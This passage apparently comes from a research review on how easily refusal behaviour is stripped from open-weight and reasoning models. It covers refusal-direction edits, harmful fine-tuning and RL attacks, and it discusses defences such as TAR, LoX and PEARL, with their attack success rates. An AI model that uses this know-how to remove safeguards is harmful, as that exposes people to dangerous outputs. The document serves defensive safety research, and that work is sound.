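After direction-based edits, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than those of the older models. In both Qwen pairs, the newer model refused more by about the same margin before and after editing. The newer Gemma model refused slightly more than the older one overall after editing, but only because it refused more requests for malicious code. It refused fewer of the other requests.

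OLMo is the clearest case of greater resistance because its two models refused almost equally often before editing. It was also the only pair whose change after direction-based edits exceeded the estimated variation between runs under both of Young's methods for modeling that variation. The variation was large, with repeated edits on the smaller Qwen pair typically changing refusal by 9 points, and by 25 in one case. That pair's 14-point rise after the more flexible edit also disappeared in the second run.

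These results are weak evidence about the effects of reasoning training. Young used instruction-tuned models with any reasoning mode switched off, so the chain of thought couldn't contribute to refusal. The largest rise was between two chat models, because the newer OLMo model was the Instruct version rather than the Think version, which was trained with much heavier RL.

Depending on the pair, the newer model also differs in size, number of layers, attention mechanism or post-training, or can accept images. The two OLMo models have the same nominal size and number of layers, which makes them a closer match than most, but their attention mechanisms and post-training differ. Young suggests that more varied wording at the start of refusals could make a single direction less effective, citing a result from a much smaller OLMo model, but didn't test this explanation.

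OLMo's resistance also disappeared under the more flexible edit, after which the newer model refused 10.8% of requests and the older one 13.3%. Another publicly released edit of Olmo 3.1 32B reduced refusals to 0.7% with little loss of ability. The newer model's added resistance was specific to one family of edits.

### Resistance to an edit doesn't carry over to fine-tuning

The most direct evidence comes from *INSEP* (2026), which compared several defences on the small chat model Llama-3.2-1B. The defended models differed greatly in their resistance to edits to the refusal direction but little in their resistance to fine-tuning. Under the strongest edits, their harm scores differed by up to 0.83. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, every defended model scored within 0.07 of the undefended one.

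These defences were added deliberately, whereas any protection from heavy RL would be a side effect. But they show that a model can be hard to edit without being hard to fine-tune. Conversely, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that two defences designed against fine-tuning, including TAR, failed when the refusal direction was removed.

A model doesn't need heavy RL to resist these edits, and a short, targeted stage of training could be enough. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models with guidance from classifiers that read their activations. Attempts to remove the refusal direction then raised the models' StrongREJECT scores by no more than 0.07, while the score of an ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 0.09 to 0.76.

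There may still be a weaker link between how widely refusal is distributed in a model and how much fine-tuning is needed to remove it. *HARC* (2026) strengthened Llama-3.1-8B by linking its internal signals for harmfulness and refusal, but fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid the improvement. A defence that changed more of the activations lasted until about 400 examples. The paper argues that changes confined to a small part of activation space are easier to reverse. By the same logic, removing refusal from a reasoning model might take somewhat more fine-tuning if refusal is more widely distributed in it.

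If such an effect exists in gpt-oss-20b, it was too small to stop the Microsoft team from removing most of the model's refusals by training on a single request. Fine-tuning can change both carriers of refusal at once, because the retrained model also writes new chains of thought. In the Bristol study, for example, the fine-tuned R1 model rarely considered safety in its reasoning. In a similar condition, Yang and colleagues let the model rewrite its reasoning and reversed 94% of refusals, more than when they kept the original reasoning.

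## Why might a larger training budget fail to protect safety behavior?

Reasoning models received much more post-training than chat models, yet in Microsoft's test both ended up about equally likely to answer harmful requests. Four explanations could account for this, and several may be true at once. They imply different effects from further training.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The added budget trained other skills | Robustness depends on the amount of safety training, not on total post-training |
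| RL carries little information and changes the weights modestly | Refusals are about as easy to remove after heavy RL as before it |
| Safety training stops producing a signal once a model refuses reliably | More RL on requests the model already refuses adds little, but harder requests still help |
| Nothing in the objective rewards surviving later training | More safety training of the usual kind adds little, while training against simulated attacks adds more |

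### The budget went elsewhere

DeepSeek and other developers spent most of the added compute on mathematics, code and agent tasks. If only safety training protects refusals, R1 provides no evidence about whether a larger budget helps, because the compute spent on its safety training may hardly have grown.

This explanation fits gpt-oss less well, because OpenAI trained it to reason about safety policies and its refusals were still easy to remove, although the amount of that training is unknown. The explanation also doesn't show why ordinary safety training is easy to undo, as it was in Llama-2-7b-Chat even after repeated rounds of RLHF on safety data.

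### How much can a yes-or-no reward teach?

In supervised fine-tuning, every token of an example answer contributes to the loss. In RL, a model may write thousands of tokens and get a single verdict. If $p$ is the chance that an answer earns a yes-or-no reward $r$, the information in the verdict is at most its entropy:

$$H(r) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \le 1 \text{ bit}$$

A pass/fail grade on an answer provides one bit of information only when success and failure are equally likely. If the result is the same 99% of the time, the grade provides 0.08 bits on average. The blog post *bits per sample* explains that RL is inefficient because each answer takes a lot of compute to generate and, for most of training, the model also learns less from it.

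*LoRA Without Regret* (2025) applies the limit of one bit per answer to R1-Zero, whose 5.3 million answers could supply at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. The separate reward for correct formatting could at most double this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that text provides about 3 bits of information per token late in pretraining. At that rate, V3-Base's 14.8 trillion tokens carried about 44 trillion bits, roughly eight million times as much as R1-Zero's rewards for correct answers.

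R1's harmlessness rewards carried even less information. If the final stage included about 2,000 harmlessness questions with 16 answers each, and each score was effectively a yes or no, the rewards supplied at most 32,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes. DeepSeek's reward model may have given finer scores, which can carry more information.

Rewards can change a model's behavior a lot even when they carry little information. R1-Zero became far better at competition mathematics, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats this kind of success as a puzzle. One plausible explanation is that pretraining had already given the model most of the skills it needed, and the rewards made it use them more often. If refusal training works the same way, it makes refusal the model's usual response without removing its ability to comply with harmful requests, and fine-tuning on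 a few harmful examples could make it comply again.

The small amount of information in the reinforcement learning signal can't fully explain why safety behavior is fragile. Llama-2-7b-Chat's safety behavior was fragile even though its training included supervised fine-tuning, which provides a signal on every token, as well as RLHF.

### RL changes the weights less than supervised fine-tuning does

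If RL barely alters a model, a little retraining might reverse its effects. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published weights from before and after RL or related preference training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of a model's weights stayed effectively the same, and the figure for R1-Zero was 86.0%. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

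Rounding makes RL appear to change fewer weights than it does. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The next value above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. Using a test designed for this format, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, so that more updates were large enough to register, most of the apparent sparsity vanished. RL probably changes many weights by amounts too small to store. In R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, only 2.8% of weights were unchanged, which is another reason not to treat distilled models as small versions of an RL-trained one.

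The number of changed weights is also a poor guide to what a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using both RL and supervised fine-tuning under many settings. For the same improvement on the new task, RL left scores on older benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's output probabilities $\pi$ had moved from the original ones $\pi_0$ on the new task:

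$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

A curve fitted to this measure explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. RL moves a model less because it reinforces answers the model was already fairly likely to give.

The benchmarks didn't test refusals. If refusals behave like the abilities they did test, RL on mathematics should neither weaken nor strengthen them much. That would explain why heavy RL gave no clear protection. It would also help an attacker who uses RL, because the attack could remove refusals without changing much else, as Feng and colleagues found in chat models.

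### Safety training runs out of failures

A third problem is that under GRPO, the model learns nothing from the rewards when every answer in a group earns the same one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a refusal earns 1 and a harmful answer earns 0. If all eight answers to a harmful request are refusals, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0.

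If the model refuses each time with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent answers contains both refusals and harmful answers with probability

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a model refuses 99% of the time and training samples eight answers per request, about 92% of groups contain only refusals ($0.99^8 \approx 0.92$) and give no signal. The chance that all eight answers comply is negligible. Larger groups help only a little.

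| Refusal rate | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 16 with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Groups that contain both refusals and harmful answers still give a strong training signal. With seven refusals and one harmful answer, the harmful answer has an advantage of −2.65 and each refusal has one of 0.38, so training keeps correcting rare failures. But a model that refuses every time gets the same signal whether a small or a large change to its weights would make it comply. A developer could therefore run this training for ten times as long without making the refusals much harder to remove.

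Graded scores would avoid exact ties, but when all the answers are safe, dividing by the scores' tiny standard deviation can magnify differences that have little to do with safety. Harder requests, which the model still sometimes answers, provide a better training signal.

In October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues derived the formula for mixed groups in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* and studied the problem in Qwen3 and distilled R1 models. They focused mainly on the opposite extreme, where a model almost never refuses. In their preliminary experiment, half of the groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe, so GRPO could not use them to push the model towards safety. A commonly added term that encourages variety then made the unsafe answers more diverse.

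Their remedy combined several changes, including supervised examples of safe answers. For Qwen3-8B, they averaged the harmful-answer rates on three benchmarks and the needless-refusal rate on a fourth. Ordinary GRPO lowered this average from 19.6% to 15.5%, and their method lowered it to 1.9%. Three existing methods for handling groups without contrast did no better than ordinary GRPO, so adjusting the advantage calculation may not be enough.

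Chen and colleagues regard the loss of signal as less serious when a model already refuses the request, which makes sense for safety at release. For fine-tuning robustness, this may be the more important case. They didn't fine-tune their models against the safety training, so this is still a hypothesis.

The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who uses RL, but the attacker's training signal grows as the attack begins to work, while the developer's shrinks as refusals become reliable. gpt-oss-20b initially gave harmful answers to about 3% of requests. If every request had that chance of a harmful answer, 22% of groups of eight answers would contain at least one.

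### What happens when training aims at durability?

Ordinary safety training scores a model as it is now. Two models that refuse equally often get the same score, even if one loses its refusals after ten harmful examples and the other after ten thousand. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put survival into the objective. Their method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the original weights $\theta$ so that the attacks work less well:

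$$\min_\theta \;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first loss is high if the model is unsafe after an attack, the second is high if the model loses general ability, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance between them. The choice of loss greatly affected how much of an attack the model could disrupt. When the team tried to maximize the attacker's prediction errors, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps. When they rewarded uncertainty in the attacked model's predictions instead, the model eventually learned to disrupt the whole attack.

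TAR protected against the recovery of dangerous knowledge much better than it protected refusals. An unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%. The model protected with TAR averaged 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, while the four other methods tested ended between 61% and 66%. But TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated knowledge questions from 67.3% to 54.7%. In the refusal experiment, the attack success rate averaged 63.9% across five attacks with TAR and 72.5% without it, and a score for conversation quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3. TAR was also less reliable against attacks unlike those in its training, and TamperBench later found a severe loss of general ability in a protected model.

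Low-rank extrapolation (LoX) needs no further training. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, take the change $\Delta W$ that safety training made to a model's weights, find its few largest components, and exaggerate them:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha\,\text{Proj}_k(\Delta W)$$

Here $\text{Proj}_k$ keeps the $k$ largest components and $\alpha$ sets the amount of exaggeration. For Llama-2-7B, the team used six components and an $\alpha$ of 1.25. The table shows the ASR after five kinds of fine-tuning.

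| Later fine-tuning | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 11% | 0% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
| Harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| Training the model to adopt an obedient identity | 84.3% | 42.3% |

LoX made the model more robust by enlarging the change in the right directions, without any extra training data. This gives some support to the idea that safety training is fragile because it changes the model too little. But the protection was uneven. On a version of Llama-2-7B with less safety training, LoX raised the attack success rate (ASR) after the identity attack from 69.3% to 81.3%. On Mistral-7B, it lowered the ASR after fine-tuning on Alpaca by only 3 points. It gave no benefit under the most aggressive mathematics fine-tuning tested, and enlarging the change too much made models produce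 nonsense.

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (November 2026), He, Jiang and colleagues tested how long training can keep an unwanted behavior from returning. They planted one of two behaviors in gpt-oss-20b, either following hints to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions or giving harmful advice as a side effect of training on insecure code. They then suppressed the behavior and tried to bring it back.

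PEARL is a version of GRPO that starts some answers partway through a bad response and rewards the model for recovering. This trains the model on situations it would rarely reach by itself once it behaves well.

| How often the behavior occurred in gpt-oss-20b | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following hints, after suppression | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| … then 2,000 examples of following hints | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
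| … or 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Harmful advice, after suppression | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| … then 18,000 examples of insecure code | 14.8% | 6.3% | Under 2% |

Before suppression, the rates were 70.3% for following hints and 29.5% for harmful advice. PEARL also held up better on harmful advice than a version of GRPO that sampled the same number of answers per prompt, so its advantage came more from the situations used in training than from the number of answers sampled.

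The results for hints were mixed. The original gpt-oss-20b followed 26.1% of hints before any of this training, and with PEARL it still followed slightly fewer than that after 2,000 examples. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, the effect of supervised fine-tuning lasted longer than that of PEARL under the same attack. GRPO alone failed on Qwen3-4B, which followed 71.9% of hints before the training and 74.8% after it, apparently because too few of its answers were good enough to provide a contrast.

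Neither experiment tested whether refusals survive harmful fine-tuning. Training on insecure code is an indirect way to bring back harmful advice, and it had initially produced such advice in less than a third of responses. Training directly on harmful answers would be a harder test.

### The case for a larger safety budget

These results don't rule out that much more safety training would make refusals harder to remove. Training R1 and its precursor took about thirty times as many GPU-hours as V3's post-training, but nobody has published an experiment that scales up safety training by a similar factor. The evidence so far counts mainly against the idea that post-training of any kind protects refusals.

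Perin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on either 22,500 or 65,600 examples of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, a roughly threefold difference. All four models started with an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, which avoids the problem of unequal starting points. The table shows the ASR after fine-tuning, without LoX.

| Model | Preference examples | After GSM8K | After Alpaca | After the identity attack |
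|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22,500 | 47% | 69% | 69.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 65,600 | 11% | 32% | 84.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 22,500 | 12% | 80% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 65,600 | 22% | 69% | 36.6% |

More data lowered the attack success rate in four of the six comparisons. For Llama, it helped a lot against harmless fine-tuning but not against the attack meant to remove refusals. The individual figures are uncertain because the paper reports the GSM8K comparison on Llama as 47% and 11% in one place and as 33% and 15% in another. Still, the results are more encouraging than those of Ji and colleagues, who used at most 10,000 safety examples and found that models trained on more of them lost their safety faster.

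*Beyond Safe Data* describes a much larger intervention, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on 100 billion tokens of pretraining text with a short safety verdict inserted after every passage of roughly 100 words. As the budget hypothesis would predict, the model quickly stopped writing verdicts under harmful fine-tuning if it had learned to write them only in post-training, but continued for longer if it had also learned to in pretraining.

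However, that test assumed that a company controlled the fine-tuning service, mixed a few safety examples into the customer's data and made every response begin with a verdict. Without those last two measures, which an attacker can leave out when fine-tuning an open-weight model, the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning was 79.5% instead of 7.0%. Extensive safety training at the earliest stage was not enough to stop an attacker with full control, although the attack may still have required more resources than one on an ordinary model.

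A thirtyfold increase in safety training would help only if it gave the model more to learn. With GRPO, spending the extra GPU-hours on requests that the model already refuses would mostly produce groups of identical refusals, which would teach it little. A fair test of the larger budget would need a steady supply of new requests that the model still gets wrong, or simulated attacks that make it fail again.
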